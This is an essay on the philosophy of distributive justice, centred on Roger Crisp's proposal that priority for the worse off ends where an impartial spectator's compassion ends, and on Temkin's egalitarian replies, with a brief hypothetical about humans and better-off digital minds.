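# Compassion as the measure of having enough, and whose compassion sets it

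## Equality, priority and having enough

The ethics of distribution is the part of moral philosophy that compares ways good and bad lives can be spread among people and asks whether those with worse lives have a special claim to help. Some views hold that they do, but only until they have enough. In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), the British philosopher Roger Crisp proposed using compassion to find that point. In his view, the badly off come first for as long as an impartial spectator, an imagined judge who favours nobody, would feel compassion for them.

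Suppose that in the future humans share the world with conscious AI beings whose lives go far better than any human life. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes several ways this could happen. A mind on fast enough hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, and its designers might spare it boredom and pain. It might also get much more well-being from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom think that if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, that would be a powerful argument for favouring the digital minds when energy is scarce. The humans could reply that they are worse off. Up to what level of well-being would that give them a special claim to help, and who could say what that level is?

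The same conflict can arise inside a family. Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with one healthy, happy child and another who has a painful handicap. Moving to the city would get the second child special treatment, while moving to the suburbs would let the first child flourish. The first child would gain substantially more from the suburbs than the second would from the city. A utilitarian, who looks only at the sum of benefits, would choose the suburbs. Nagel thought it more urgent to benefit the second child, though he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this. In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit (1995) found two different ideas in Nagel's thinking about the case, one about equality and one about priority.

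### Welfare numbers

Philosophers in this debate use a number to represent how good each life is for the one who lives it. Crisp begins with two outcomes for the same two groups of a thousand people each. In the first, everyone is at 50. In the second, one group is at 10 and the other at 90. In both, nobody deserves to be better off than anybody else.

The numbers look more exact than they are. Crisp does not tie them to a precise measure or a particular theory of welfare, so a higher number may mean more happiness, better health, a longer life or something else that makes a life go well. Parfit believes that even the real differences between lives are imprecise. To keep his examples simple, he also assumes that whoever is worse off now is worse off over life as a whole.

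Each unit must, though, be a roughly equal benefit whoever gets it, so a person who goes from 9 to 10 gains as much as a person who goes from 99 to 100. Money is different. A hundred pounds usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and a utilitarian will often want the poor person to have it for that reason. The units of welfare already include that effect. Both of Crisp's outcomes total 100,000, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either. Anyone who prefers 50/50 to 10/90 must therefore care about something besides the total.

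### Equality and levelling down

Egalitarianism, in the sense used here, is the view that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, gives the reason most egalitarians of this kind would give, which is that such inequality is unfair.

Inequality often causes envy and conflict, or puts some people in the power of others, but someone can object to these effects without believing that inequality is bad in itself, as an egalitarian in this sense does. Parfit separates the two concerns by imagining two populations that have never heard of each other, as if nobody had yet crossed the Atlantic. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everybody is at 140. The unequal state has the higher average, and its inequality can't cause envy or servility because neither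 population knows that the other exists. Someone who still thinks the unequal state is worse because it is unequal believes that inequality is bad apart from its effects.

Almost all egalitarians care about how well off people are as well as about equality. Parfit compares three outcomes with different welfare levels: everyone at 150; half at 199 and half at 200; half at 101 and half at 200. Most egalitarians would prefer the second to the first, because it is far better for everyone and only slightly unequal. They would prefer the first to the third, which has a slightly higher average but a very large gap. They have to judge case by case how much equality should count against total welfare, and Parfit sees no principled way to settle it.

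The best-known difficulty for egalitarianism is the levelling-down objection. Crisp illustrates it with another pair of outcomes. In the first, everyone is at 9; in the second, one group is at 99 and the other at 100. Everyone is far better off in the second, but only the first is perfectly equal, so an egalitarian has to say that 9/9 is better than 99/100 in at least one respect. Temkin imagines a world in which half the people are blind and half can see. Blinding the sighted would make this world more equal, but it would help nobody, including those who were already blind. Many people cannot believe that there is anything to be said for it.

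The levelling-down objection is aimed at the claim that levelling down is better in even one respect. An egalitarian may reply that levelling down is worse overall, since equality is only one value among several, but this doesn't answer the objection. Parfit (2012) made the more general point that a moral theory can be wrong about which facts make outcomes better or worse, even if its overall verdicts are acceptable.

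Temkin has a stronger reply. He traces the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that an outcome is never better or worse in any respect unless it is so for somebody. The Slogan fails, despite sounding like common sense, in cases of what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose the present generation uses up the earth's resources. This policy changes how people live and when they have children, and so which children they have. The people of the impoverished future could not have existed if resources had been conserved, so if their lives are worth living, the policy was not worse for them. The Slogan therefore implies that nothing is wrong with the result, which is very hard to accept.

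Crisp agrees that the Slogan should be abandoned but thinks the objection can be made without it. He replaces it with a narrower rule for choices that affect neither how many people there will be nor who they are. In such a choice, a feature of an outcome that leaves someone undeservedly worse off cannot count in that outcome's favour, except to the extent that it might make someone else better off. The rule doesn't cover the resources case, but it does cover the choice between 9/9 and 99/100. It comes close to denying what egalitarians believe, since they think fairness can make an outcome better in one respect even when it benefits nobody. Crisp concedes that the rule may have to give way if equality rests on a real value that the rule overlooks. Temkin, an egalitarian, thinks fairness is such a value, and he accepts the consequence about the blind.

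### Priority to the worse off

Parfit's second idea is prioritarianism, which keeps the concern for the worse off but not the concern for equality. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, at every level of welfare. Crisp, who rejects the view, illustrates it with a schedule of weights. Raising a person from 1 to 2 counts for 100, from 2 to 3 for 99, and so on down to the step from 100 to 101, which counts for 1. On this schedule, raising someone from 10 to 50 counts for 2,860 and raising someone from 50 to 90 counts for only 1,260, though each gains forty units, so a prioritarian prefers 50/50 to 10/90.

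On the prioritarian view, a benefit to someone at 10 matters as much as it does because that person is at 10, and it would matter just as much if nobody were at 90 or if there were nobody else. Parfit compares this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and in a sense this is because they are higher up than others, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

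This is how the view escapes the levelling-down objection. Bringing people down from 99 and 100 to 9 takes away many units, each with some positive weight, and benefits no one, so a prioritarian can say that levelling down is worse in every way. The view also explains why someone might prefer 140 for everyone in Parfit's divided world, because the people at 100 would gain, and gains at their level count for more.

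Prioritarianism also has a drawback, at least for those who thought they were egalitarians. Temkin compares a world whose two groups are at 10 and 20 with one whose groups are at 1,000 and 2,000. On both views, the second world can be better overall. An egalitarian will say it is still worse in one respect, because the gap has grown from 10 to 1,000. A prioritarian doesn't object to the gap itself, and would welcome further gains for the very best off as long as they took nothing from the others. Applied to humans and AI beings, this means that humans would have no complaint just because AI beings lived far better lives. Humans would have a stronger claim to each unit of benefit because their own level of well-being is lower, and that claim would weaken as they rose but never disappear.

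The bare priority view does not settle how strong a person's claim is at any given level. Parfit leaves the weights to judgement and accepts that a large enough benefit to the better off can outweigh a smaller one to the worse off. He also mentions in passing that some people give priority only to the badly off over the well off, and not to everyone who is worse off than someone else. On Crisp's schedule, a person at 98 still has a slightly stronger claim than a person at 99, though one may well wonder whether anything morally important is at stake at that level.

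### Having enough

In his 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, Harry Frankfurt argued that differences in money among people who all have enough are "of no moral consequence". He meant that a person has enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, to have no more than they do. His essay is the usual starting point for sufficientarianism, the view that what matters in distribution is that everyone has enough. Crisp's version measures enough in welfare, and from here on "enough" means enough welfare.

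Philosophers have usually divided sufficientarianism into two claims since Paula Casal's 2007 article, as Timmer (2021) recounts in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*. The positive claim is that it matters greatly that people have enough. The negative claim is that once they do, nothing further is owed to them as a matter of equality or priority. Someone who accepts the negative claim can still hold that more welfare is better than less above that point, but not that it matters whether one person is lower than another once both have enough.

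Many egalitarians and prioritarians also accept the positive claim. They want a social minimum and can say that falling below it is especially bad. The dispute is over the negative claim, which some sufficientarians have weakened. They hold only that the reasons for benefiting people change once those people have enough, which leaves room for some weaker concern with distribution above that level. Timmer's definition is also looser. It requires that benefits below some level have priority over benefits above it, for reasons that don't reduce to another goal such as equality, but it allows almost any rule for distributing benefits above that level.

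Like prioritarianism, the sufficiency view avoids the levelling-down objection. If the threshold for having enough is 50, everyone in the 99/100 outcome has enough, and bringing them all down to 9 would leave everyone short. In Crisp's first pair, 10/90 and 50/50, which outcome is better depends on the threshold. If it is 50, everyone has enough in the equal outcome but only half do in the unequal one, so the equal outcome is better. If it is 5, everyone has enough in both, and the view favours neither.

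If the threshold is 60, a sufficientarian who simply wants as many people as possible to have enough would prefer 10/90, where a thousand people reach the threshold, to 50/50, where nobody does. Because of results like this, most sufficientarians reject a bare headcount and want a rule that also considers how far below the threshold people are. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, argues that they should keep headcounting as one principle among others. A complete theory also needs rules for sharing benefits among people below the threshold, among people above it, and between the two groups, as well as an account of where the threshold is and why reaching it matters.

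It is harder to justify where the line is placed. The negative claim implies that humans who live beside AI beings lose their special claim entirely at some level, however far above them the AI beings are. Those humans would reasonably want to know why it stops there and not a little higher. Frankfurt's appeal to reasonable contentment helps only if there is some way to tell when contentment is reasonable. An interested party is a poor judge of that, whether a human who wants more or an AI being that would have to give something up.

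### The impartial spectator

Adam Smith described a way of judging without favour in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, Smith thought sympathy is what we feel when we imagine ourselves in another person's circumstances. Real spectators are often ignorant or have something at stake, so his standard was what a well-informed spectator with no stake in the matter would feel. A feeling deserves moral approval if such a spectator would share it, and we judge our own conduct by trying to see it as the spectator would. Scholars disagree about how much the spectator knows and feels; Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, takes a modest view of its powers. Later philosophers used the spectator to judge distributions rather than conduct, and utilitarians imagined a benevolent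 spectator who counts equal benefits equally. Crisp makes the spectator compassionate as well, and holds that a being has enough at the point where that compassion ends.

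## Crisp's view: priority ends where the spectator's compassion ends

Crisp reaches this view by elimination, after rejecting egalitarianism. Suppose you have one holiday in Disneyland to give away. Anya has had a miserable childhood so far and Bikhu a wonderful one, and neither is responsible for this. They would enjoy the holiday equally. Crisp can accept that Anya has a claim to it, but he denies that the inequality between the two children is therefore bad in itself. You can consider who is worse off when giving something away without seeing any point in spoiling Bikhu's childhood. Crisp still has to explain why Anya comes first, and say whether she would still come first if both childhoods had been wonderful and hers only slightly less so.

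### Weighing benefits by who gets them

Crisp thinks the simplest rule, always helping whoever is worst off, goes wrong when that person can gain only a little. He draws the rule from Nagel, who suggested looking at each outcome from everyone's point of view and choosing the one to which the strongest objection is weakest. Crisp imagines a woman at 8.9 who is in serious pain, a thousand people at 9.1 whose pain is almost as bad, and another thousand at 100. You can either give the woman a chocolate, which raises her to 9, or raise everyone at 9.1 to 100. The rule requires giving her the chocolate, which Crisp thinks is almost as absurd as levelling down.

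A better rule would also consider how many people gain and how much. Crisp calls this the weighted priority view, and his schedule of weights is one way to make it exact. It stops at 101, which he takes to be the highest welfare level anyone can reach. These are some of the steps:

| Rise in welfare level | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 100 |
| 2 to 3 | 99 |
| 50 to 51 | 51 |
| 80 to 81 | 21 |
| 90 to 91 | 11 |
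| 98 to 99 | 3 |
| 100 to 101 | 1 |

A gain of several units is worth the sum of their weights. One unit for a person at 1 is worth 100. Two units for a person at 2 are worth 99 plus 98, or 197, and three units for a person at 98 are worth 6. If two people at 1 could each gain a unit, their combined gain would be worth 200, more than the 197 for the person at 2. A larger benefit, or a larger number of people, can therefore make up for a difference in level.

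This also produces the wrong result in Crisp's example, where ten people are at 1, 15,000 people are at 98, and we can help one group or the other. In Pain Relief, each of the ten rises from 1 to 51. In Chocolates, each of the 15,000 gets a really good chocolate and rises from 98 to 99. The fifty steps from 1 to 51 have weights from 100 down to 51, which add up to 3,775 for each person and 37,750 for all ten. The step from 98 to 99 has a weight of only 3, but 15,000 people take it, for a total of 45,000. By these weights, you should hand out the chocolates and leave the ten people in pain.

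The weights do help the ten, since without them the chocolates would provide 15,000 units of welfare and the pain relief only 500. But 12,584 chocolates are still enough to outweigh the pain relief, and a steeper table would only raise that number. As long as each chocolate counts for something and the counts add up, some number of chocolates will outweigh any amount of pain relief. Crisp points out that dropping the extra weight only at higher levels would not help. If every step above 60 counted for 1, say, it would take 37,751 chocolates. The principle he ends up with therefore has to do more than switch off the extra weight above a threshold.

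### The Beverly Hills case

The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested fixing this by letting numbers matter less the better off people are. The first rich person to get a chocolate would count for 3, the next for a little less, and so on towards zero. If each counted for 99.9 per cent of the one before, for instance, the total could never exceed 3,000 however many people got chocolates. Relieving even one of the ten people in pain would count for 3,775, so it would come first.

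Crisp answers with a case he calls Beverly Hills. Ten people are at 80 and 10,000 are at 90. You can give the ten a supply of Lafite 1982, raising each to 82, or give the 10,000 a supply of Latour 1982, raising each to 92. Anyone who thinks wine too trivial can substitute another good. Crisp puts the value of the Lafite at 390. His own table gives 410, since the two steps from 80 to 82 have weights of 21 and 20, but the slip doesn't affect his argument. Without any discount for numbers, the Latour would be worth 210,000. He then supposes a discount so steep that the Latour is worth less than the Lafite. You would then have to benefit ten very well-off people rather than 10,000 who are slightly better off, which he finds absurd.

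A prioritarian doesn't have to accept so steep a discount. Under the 99.9 per cent rule, no number of chocolates can outweigh the claims of people in pain, yet the Latour is still worth about 21,000, far more than the Lafite. So a prioritarian can avoid giving numbers too much weight without giving them too little. But Crisp has a simpler version of the case that doesn't depend on numbers. In it, there are as many people at 80 as at 90, and each would gain the same amount. A prioritarian must say that it is better to benefit the people at 80, and on Crisp's table it is almost twice as good, 41 for each of them against 21. Crisp sees no reason to prefer them. If he is right that they have no stronger claim, no adjustment of the weights will save prioritarianism, because prioritarians believe that the worse off have a stronger claim at every level.

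How far to trust this judgement depends partly on how one imagines the case. Temkin took it to be about rich people in the actual world, and railed against giving them more fine wine while millions of children die every year from preventable causes. Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, replied that the Beverly Hills case is set in a world of its own, where a god can rain down cases of wine on either of two groups and no one else exists. He admits that his labels for the groups, Rich and Super-rich, are misleading, because the numbers represent welfare, not money. But he chose the name Beverly Hills because many people already believe that those who live there have enough, and he wanted to sharpen that belief into a general principle.

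The number 80 does not describe a life, so readers have to imagine one, and what they imagine may bias their judgment. If they picture millionaires, they have probably decided that people at 80 have enough before comparing them with anyone. Someone who pictures a happy life that ends at fifty-five, next to others that last until seventy, may find it harder to be indifferent about who benefits.

### A compassionate spectator

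Crisp now has to reconcile two judgements, that people in pain at 1 have a special claim and that people with fine wine at 80 have none. A line somewhere in between would fit both, but it would be arbitrary without a reason for putting it there. The philosopher Richard Arneson had doubted that anyone could single out one level as enough. In answer, Crisp proposes that the impartial spectator's compassion sets that level.

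The benevolence of the utilitarian's spectator attracts many people to utilitarianism, but it also troubles many, because such a spectator would not mind whether a unit of welfare went to someone at a welfare level of 10 or to someone at 90. Crisp thinks that a truly virtuous spectator would mind. He regards a lack of special concern for the badly off as a vice, and compassion as the missing virtue. He therefore keeps the utilitarian's method of ranking outcomes as an impartial spectator would, but makes that spectator compassionate.

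Crisp is trying to find out what justice requires in distribution, so it would not help him to imagine a just spectator, who would already know. Compassion looks like a more independent place to start. It is still a choice, and he concedes that a pragmatic or tough-minded spectator would arrive at quite different principles. He relies on his readers to agree that compassion is admirable, and most of them will. But his view also depends on the spectator's compassion ending at some point. Readers could admire compassion and still imagine a spectator whose compassion fades gradually as people's lives improve and never quite ends, which would lead back to prioritarianism.

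Everyday compassion is also too partial for this purpose. Suffering we see moves us more than suffering we only hear about, and our friends' troubles move us more than strangers' do. Crisp therefore gives the spectator what he calls a theorized version of the virtue, without this partiality. Utilitarians did the same with benevolence, which in ordinary life means helping friends and neighbours but which the utilitarian spectator extends equally to everyone. Crisp's spectator keeps everyday compassion's concern for particular people. Critics often complain that utilitarians care about happiness and not about the individuals who have it, and Crisp thinks nobody could say this of a spectator who feels for each badly off person separately.

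Theorized compassion differs from everyday compassion in another way, on which the argument depends more heavily. Imagine someone whose life is going very well but who has quite a severe headache, and a painkiller is available. A compassionate person would surely want her to have it. If the spectator would too, compassion seems to reach well above any threshold. Crisp replies that within his theory this concern is benevolence, because theorized compassion consists in giving special weight to the interests of the badly off, and she is not badly off. The spectator can still want her to have the painkiller because it would do her good. But this matters no more than an equal benefit to anyone else above the threshold, and a nontrivial benefit to someone below it comes first.

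This is consistent, but it leads to the charge that Crisp's account is circular. If theorized compassion by definition goes only to the badly off, we cannot find out who is badly off by looking for the point where it stops.

### The Compassion Principle

Crisp combines these ideas in his Compassion Principle. Its first clause gives absolute priority to people below the compassion threshold. Any nontrivial benefit to one of them outranks benefits of any size to any number of people above it. In Pain Relief, if the threshold is above 1 and no higher than 98, and the relief is nontrivial, no number of chocolates can outweigh relieving the ten people's pain.

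Among people below the threshold, the principle is a form of weighted priority: a benefit matters more the worse off its recipients are, the more of them there are, and the larger it is. Crisp does not say how much each factor should count, which matters in one of his own cases. One person is in a torture chamber, at 1. Several thousand people have migraines and are at 20, just below the threshold. You can release the prisoner, who would rise to 20, or cure all the migraines, which would raise each of the others to 21. With the weights in Crisp's table, the release is worth 1,729 and each cure is worth 81, so curing 22 migraines would be better than ending the torture. Crisp replies that the principle does not commit him to any particular weighting of numbers, so he can give the size of the benefit enough weight that the prisoner comes first.

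Prioritarians could also give extra weight to large benefits at every level of welfare, and so rank Pain Relief above Chocolates without any threshold. The Chocolates case is therefore a weaker objection to prioritarianism than it first appears, and Crisp's argument for a threshold rests mainly on the Beverly Hills case.

Above the threshold, nobody has priority. If the numbers and the benefits are equal in Beverly Hills, the principle gives no reason to prefer the people at 80. Crisp calls utilitarianism one plausible view of what to do among people who have enough, and he leans towards it when he discusses the wine, but he stresses that compassion below the threshold has no implications for what should happen above it. Someone could accept the whole principle and still believe that, among the well off, benefits should go to those who deserve them.

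The last clause denies priority to people below the threshold when they stand to gain only something trivial, because Crisp thinks compassion is concerned only with more than trivial benefits. Without this exemption, absolute priority would put giving one chocolate to a person just below the threshold ahead of saving the sight of any number of people just above it. Crisp gives no test for when a benefit is trivial. In one illustration he assumes that a gain of two units is large enough to count, and a gain of that size would still take priority over any benefits to people above the threshold.

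Crisp doesn't settle on a number for the threshold either. He says that compassion for any being, human or animal, is appropriate until that being has enough welfare to live a sufficiently good life. He sets the threshold at 25 in one illustration and at 5 in another, just to make the examples work. Beyond that, he offers only an intuition that a long and good human life is enough for anyone.

He also considers whether the spectator should look at people's lives as a whole or at how they are faring now. Suppose you have a spare cinema ticket. Rich is usually at 100 but is at 10 today because of a very bad headache, while Poor is always at 10. The ticket would raise the present level of either by one unit, and Crisp thinks compassion favours Poor. In another case, Rich is dying painfully over several days. She is at 5 now, though her life as a whole is at 100. You can buy her pain relief,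 which would raise her present level to 25 and her life as a whole to 101, or give the money to Poor, whose present level and life as a whole would both rise from 30 to 31. Here he thinks compassion favours Rich.

Crisp concludes that both kinds of assessment matter, and that present suffering matters especially. Someone can therefore have a wonderful life and still qualify for compassionate priority during a few terrible days. This makes the headache case less clear. If a flourishing person in enough pain can qualify for the spectator's compassion, then the person who wants a painkiller must be suffering too little to qualify, and Crisp has no rule for how much pain is enough.

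### Whose compassion?

Temkin understood Crisp to mean, roughly, that one person should have priority over another only if the first person's situation warrants more compassion, and he took the compassion in question to be ours. That version of the view would be easy to attack, because our sympathies are uneven and fade, and it would be strange if the claims of the badly off depended on them. Crisp replied that he had meant the spectator's compassion, and that the virtue he was trying to understand was justice. The imaginary spectator is a heuristic for working out what people have a just claim to, and Crisp designed the spectator's compassion to follow just claims.

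On this account, people in misery would have just as strong a claim if nobody alive cared about them, and widespread sympathy for a millionaire with a headache would not create one. Crisp doesn't deny that our own compassion may call for special concern for the worse off, but he says this was not his topic.

Temkin also tried to separate compassion from fairness. He imagined that John is much worse off than Judy, either through bad luck or through a choice he freely made. Temkin thought a compassionate person would feel the same compassion for John in both cases, but would be less inclined to help him if his situation was his own fault. Since compassion can't explain the difference in willingness to help, Temkin thinks fairness does. Crisp doubts that most compassionate people would feel the same about John in both cases, but his answer doesn't depend on this. If John is responsible for his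 situation, he may have a weaker claim to help, and a spectator whose compassion follows just claims would then feel less for him, or nothing. Crisp expects Temkin to object that this treats fairness as if it were compassion, and replies that desert makes the difference.

This is an odd answer from Crisp, who has doubts about desert himself. Later in the article he suggests that our feelings about desert rest on insecure assumptions about free will, and that people who reject egalitarianism may end up rejecting desert too. If they do, they can't use desert to explain why John's choice matters. They would have to find another explanation, which Temkin already has, or say that the choice doesn't matter in itself.

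### Crisp's later work on priority

Crisp returned to distribution in the last chapter of his book *Reasons and the Good* (2006), where he again rejected the weighted priority view. Heathwood's review of the book misleadingly describes the chapter as a defence of that view. The definition Heathwood quotes from the book is almost word for word the one with which Crisp had introduced the view in 2003, also before arguing against it.

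Five years later he published *In Defence of the Priority View* (2011), a title that suggests a change of mind, in reply to the philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. They had argued that prioritarians overlook the difference between a risk that one person faces and a conflict between different people. Sanhueza Rodríguez (2018) describes their main example in *The Priority View*. A healthy woman learns that she will soon develop one of two conditions, with equal probability. The slight condition would make it difficult for her to walk more than two kilometres. The very severe one would keep her in bed, except for part of the day when others could help her into a wheelchair.

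A woman will have either a slight condition or a very severe one, and a stranger can give her one of two treatments before anyone knows which condition it will be. One treatment would cure the slight condition. The other would improve the very severe condition, so that she could sit up by herself all day but would still need help to move about. Each would do her the same amount of good if she turned out to need it, and she has no preference between them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it would be reasonable for the stranger to have no preference either.

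They then replace the woman with two large groups of people, and everybody knows which group will develop which condition. Now the stranger should help the group that faces the very severe condition. Sanhueza Rodríguez explains that the justification has changed. If the woman turns out to need the treatment she did not get, the stranger can tell her that the choice was in her interest, as far as anyone knew at the time. The stranger could not say this to people who everyone knew would be severely disabled, and it would be no comfort to them that others had recovered fully. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the gain from the lower level in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this overlooks the difference it makes when the possible losses fall on different people.

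Sanhueza Rodríguez reports that Crisp saw no difficulty for prioritarians in the two-group case, where they already favour the people who will be worse off. They have to show that it is also reasonable to favour the treatment for the very severe condition when only one person is at risk. Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2011), in *Reply to Crisp*, answered that he had failed to engage with their central claim. Their objection concerns the reasons that can justify the stranger's choice, so defending a different choice for the woman is not enough. They also argued that Crisp's example about orphans supports their side.

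Crisp had reason to answer the objection even if he still believed that priority ends at the compassion threshold, because below the threshold the Compassion Principle is itself a form of weighted priority. The objection may even be harder to answer there. Suppose the woman would be above the threshold with the slight condition and below it with the very severe one. If the stranger applied the principle to the two possible outcomes as if they were two people, treating the very severe condition would have absolute priority. Absolute priority is even further from the woman's own indifference than a heavier weight would be.

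Crisp's later remarks are compatible with the compassion threshold but do not depend on it, so the case for it still rests on the two articles of 2003. In an interview with the University of Oxford, he said that gaps in income or well-being are irrelevant in themselves and that we should care about the individuals who are badly off. This is close to what he wrote in 2003, but he mentioned neither a spectator nor a level at which the concern ends. In *Effective Justice*, Crisp and Pummer (2020) allow that how well off people are might modify our reason to benefit them, which both a prioritarian and a sufficientarian could accept. They use the phrase "sufficiency threshold" for a different idea, the point at which there may be no further reason to promote such things as the number of species.

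## The view that fairness or priority outlasts compassion

One can agree with Crisp about where compassion ends and still reject his conclusion. In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) thinks people with good lives can also warrant compassion, for instance when someone they love dies, but he lets Crisp use the word in a narrower sense. He objects that compassion is only one reason for putting the worse off first. Fairness is another, and he thinks it remains a reason after everyone has enough.

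Temkin uses "fairness" to mean how people fare compared with others who are no more deserving. His talk *Illuminating Egalitarianism* (2014) gives the example of a child who gets one piece of candy, sees another child get two, and immediately protests that this is unfair. Hausman (2014) wondered how much this explains. He imagines two hikers, one happier than the other, only one of whom is lucky enough to see an eagle. Egalitarians think it is worse if the happier hiker sees it, and Temkin's reason is that this would be comparatively unfair. But Hausman says that if "comparatively unfair" just means "unequal", we haven't made much progress. Temkin does mean something more, since he sees nothing unfair in parents freely making sacrifices so that their children will be better off than they were. This clarifies which inequalities he thinks are bad, but it doesn't explain why they are bad.

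Temkin uses the case of John, who is much worse off than Judy through either choice or bad luck, to argue that fairness and compassion are separate. He would help John in either case if doing so took few resources. If it used up resources that would otherwise go to a worthy charity, he might help John only if bad luck were the cause. Crisp attributes the difference to desert, by which he means that a John who chose badly is less deserving of assistance than Judy, not that he deserves to suffer.

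Whoever is right about John, the case can't show that fairness still matters above the compassion threshold, because John is miserable in both versions. Temkin needs a case about people who have enough.

### Andrea and Becky

Temkin asks us to imagine that his two daughters, whom he calls Andrea and Becky, will both flourish in every way that matters. They are clever and healthy, with deep friendships and fantastic careers. Andrea is a little better off in all these respects, though neither deserves the difference. She also finds a $20 bill on her walk every week, which brightens her day. Becky walks more often, takes similar paths and looks just as carefully, but never finds any money. She isn't envious, and perhaps doesn't know about her sister's luck.

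If Temkin were out with Andrea and Becky and saw a $20 bill on the ground, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, then let Becky find it. He agrees with Crisp that Becky's life doesn't call for compassion. He would favor her because Andrea's life is going to be better than hers through pure luck, and the bill would make up for a little of that. To those who retort that life isn't fair, Temkin replies that they have conceded his point, since they admit that Becky's luck is unfair and deny only that anyone need do anything about it.

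Crisp thinks Becky has no claim of justice to the money. He would still like her to have it, because finding money would be new to her and would excite her more than another find would excite Andrea. But that reason depends on Becky gaining more, and Temkin had said that Andrea never loses the thrill. If the bill would please them equally, readers who would still hide it from Andrea need a different reason, which might not be one of justice. Parents often try to treat their children alike, and a father could hide the bill for that reason without thinking that a stranger should do the same.

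Temkin then adds millions of other equally deserving people and varies how well off they are. This extends the case beyond the family and divides egalitarians from prioritarians, who both favour Becky in the original version.

| Position of the sisters | Crisp | Prioritarians | Egalitarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both far better off than everyone else | No priority for Becky | Becky before Andrea | Becky before Andrea, but her finding the money matters less than in the other two versions |
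| Both far worse off than everyone else | No priority for Becky | Becky before Andrea, by the same margin | Becky before Andrea, and Andrea's finding the money matters more than in the other two versions |
| Andrea best off, Becky worst off | No priority for Becky | Becky before Andrea, by the same margin | Becky before Andrea, by the widest margin |

For prioritarians, the value of Becky's find depends on her own welfare level, which is the same in every case. For egalitarians, it also depends on how everyone else is doing. When the sisters are the worst off of all, both groups would prefer that one of them, rather than a better-off contemporary, found the money, while Crisp would have no preference. Temkin finds the egalitarian verdicts compelling, though he admits that not everyone will.

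One can accept these verdicts without concluding that inequality is bad. *Relative Priority* defends the view that a person's good counts for more because that person is worse off than others, whatever their absolute level. On this view, neither inequality nor being worse off than others is bad in itself. A gain for Becky counts for little when nearly everyone is worse off than she is and for a great deal when everyone is better off. The same goes for Andrea, and the weights of their gains differ most when the two are at opposite ends of the distribution. This gives Temkin the verdicts he wants without requiring him to regret anyone's good fortune.

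### The bill in the stream

Crisp changes the story to bring out that regret. Temkin sees a $20 bill but can't arrange for Becky to find it, and he can't pick it up himself because he has a bad back. He can leave it for Andrea or kick it into a fast-flowing stream, where it will be lost. Becky won't know either way. If Andrea found the bill, the undeserved gap between her and Becky would widen, so Temkin's view gives him some reason to kick it into the water. Crisp can't accept this and suspects that many others can't either.

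The case is a small version of the levelling-down objection. In one way it is a cleaner test than blinding the sighted, because nobody is maimed and so our reaction can't be due to horror. The usual reply is that equality is only one value among several, which would let Temkin leave the bill alone. Temkin adds that pursuing only justice, only utility or only freedom would also have terrible results. But Crisp objects to the claim that fairness gives him any reason at all to kick the bill.

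Temkin gives a case in which unfairness seems bad though it harms nobody. A few people find rare berries that make them immortal, while everyone else will still die. A child who is afraid of death asks why she has to die when Katie doesn't. Katie's immortality has taken nothing from the child, but Temkin thinks the charge of unfairness "strikes deep and true". He doesn't say that it would be worse overall for a few people to have the berries, and he is glad not to face the decision.

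The stakes are far higher here than on the walk, and the child's complaint is hard to dismiss. But we may be moved partly by the wish that she could have a berry too. We can isolate the unfairness by imagining that there are no more berries and asking whether there is any reason at all to destroy Katie's before she eats it. People who see no reason to do so are probably responding to what the child lacks and would feel much the same about the stream.

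Arneson (2014) argues that fairness counts against levelling down. If we could improve someone's situation without making anybody else worse off, he says, it would be unfair not to, and a wish to keep everyone equal is no excuse. By this standard, kicking the bill away would be unfair to Andrea. Arneson admits that the argument assumes equality has no value in itself, so it can't prove that.

The underlying disagreement is whether an outcome can be bad in some respect without being bad for anyone. Temkin compares two outcomes in which saints are equally well off. Vicious sinners fare better than the saints in the first outcome and get what they deserve in the second. He thinks most people will judge the first outcome worse in at least one respect, though it is worse for nobody. Crisp's rule against levelling down makes an exception for desert, and Temkin wonders why there should be exactly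 one such value, though he can see why someone might believe in none or in many.

Crisp answered that he had mentioned desert only so that people who believe in it could still accept his rule. Temkin had also listed friendship, knowledge, freedom and other ideals whose value may go beyond what they do for anyone. Crisp replied that all of these can make people's lives better, and asked why any value beyond that should matter if, by definition, it makes no difference to anyone's life. This position is consistent, but it requires giving up the judgement about saints and sinners. Those who keep that judgement can't dismiss fairness merely because it sometimes benefits nobody.

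### Envy and resentment

Crisp also proposes an explanation of why people believe in this kind of fairness, which he thinks casts doubt on the belief. He modelled it on John Stuart Mill's account, which traced our sense of justice to the natural tendencies of self-defence and sympathy. Crisp's version starts with envy, which involves anger that someone else has a good thing and a desire that they lose it. Through sympathy, people come to feel this anger whenever anyone does better than anyone else. As a culture develops, the feeling turns into the principle that undeserved inequality is bad.

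Crisp's hypothesis is that the egalitarian principle originated in envy, not that today's egalitarians are envious. Temkin points out that many egalitarians feel guilty about their own good fortune, or condemn the gap between past clan leaders and their followers despite being much better off than any clan leader was. Crisp had already allowed for such cases.

Temkin's better objection is that sympathy is selective. I won't come to share your hatred of a neighbour if you have no good reason for it, though I may well take your side if the neighbour has wronged you. So if you complain about someone who is better off, I will sympathise only if I already think the complaint is reasonable. Temkin concludes that sympathy can't turn mere envy into a belief in fairness. He concedes that Crisp may have an unconscious mechanism in mind, but remarks that such claims are as problematic as they are hard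 to defeat.

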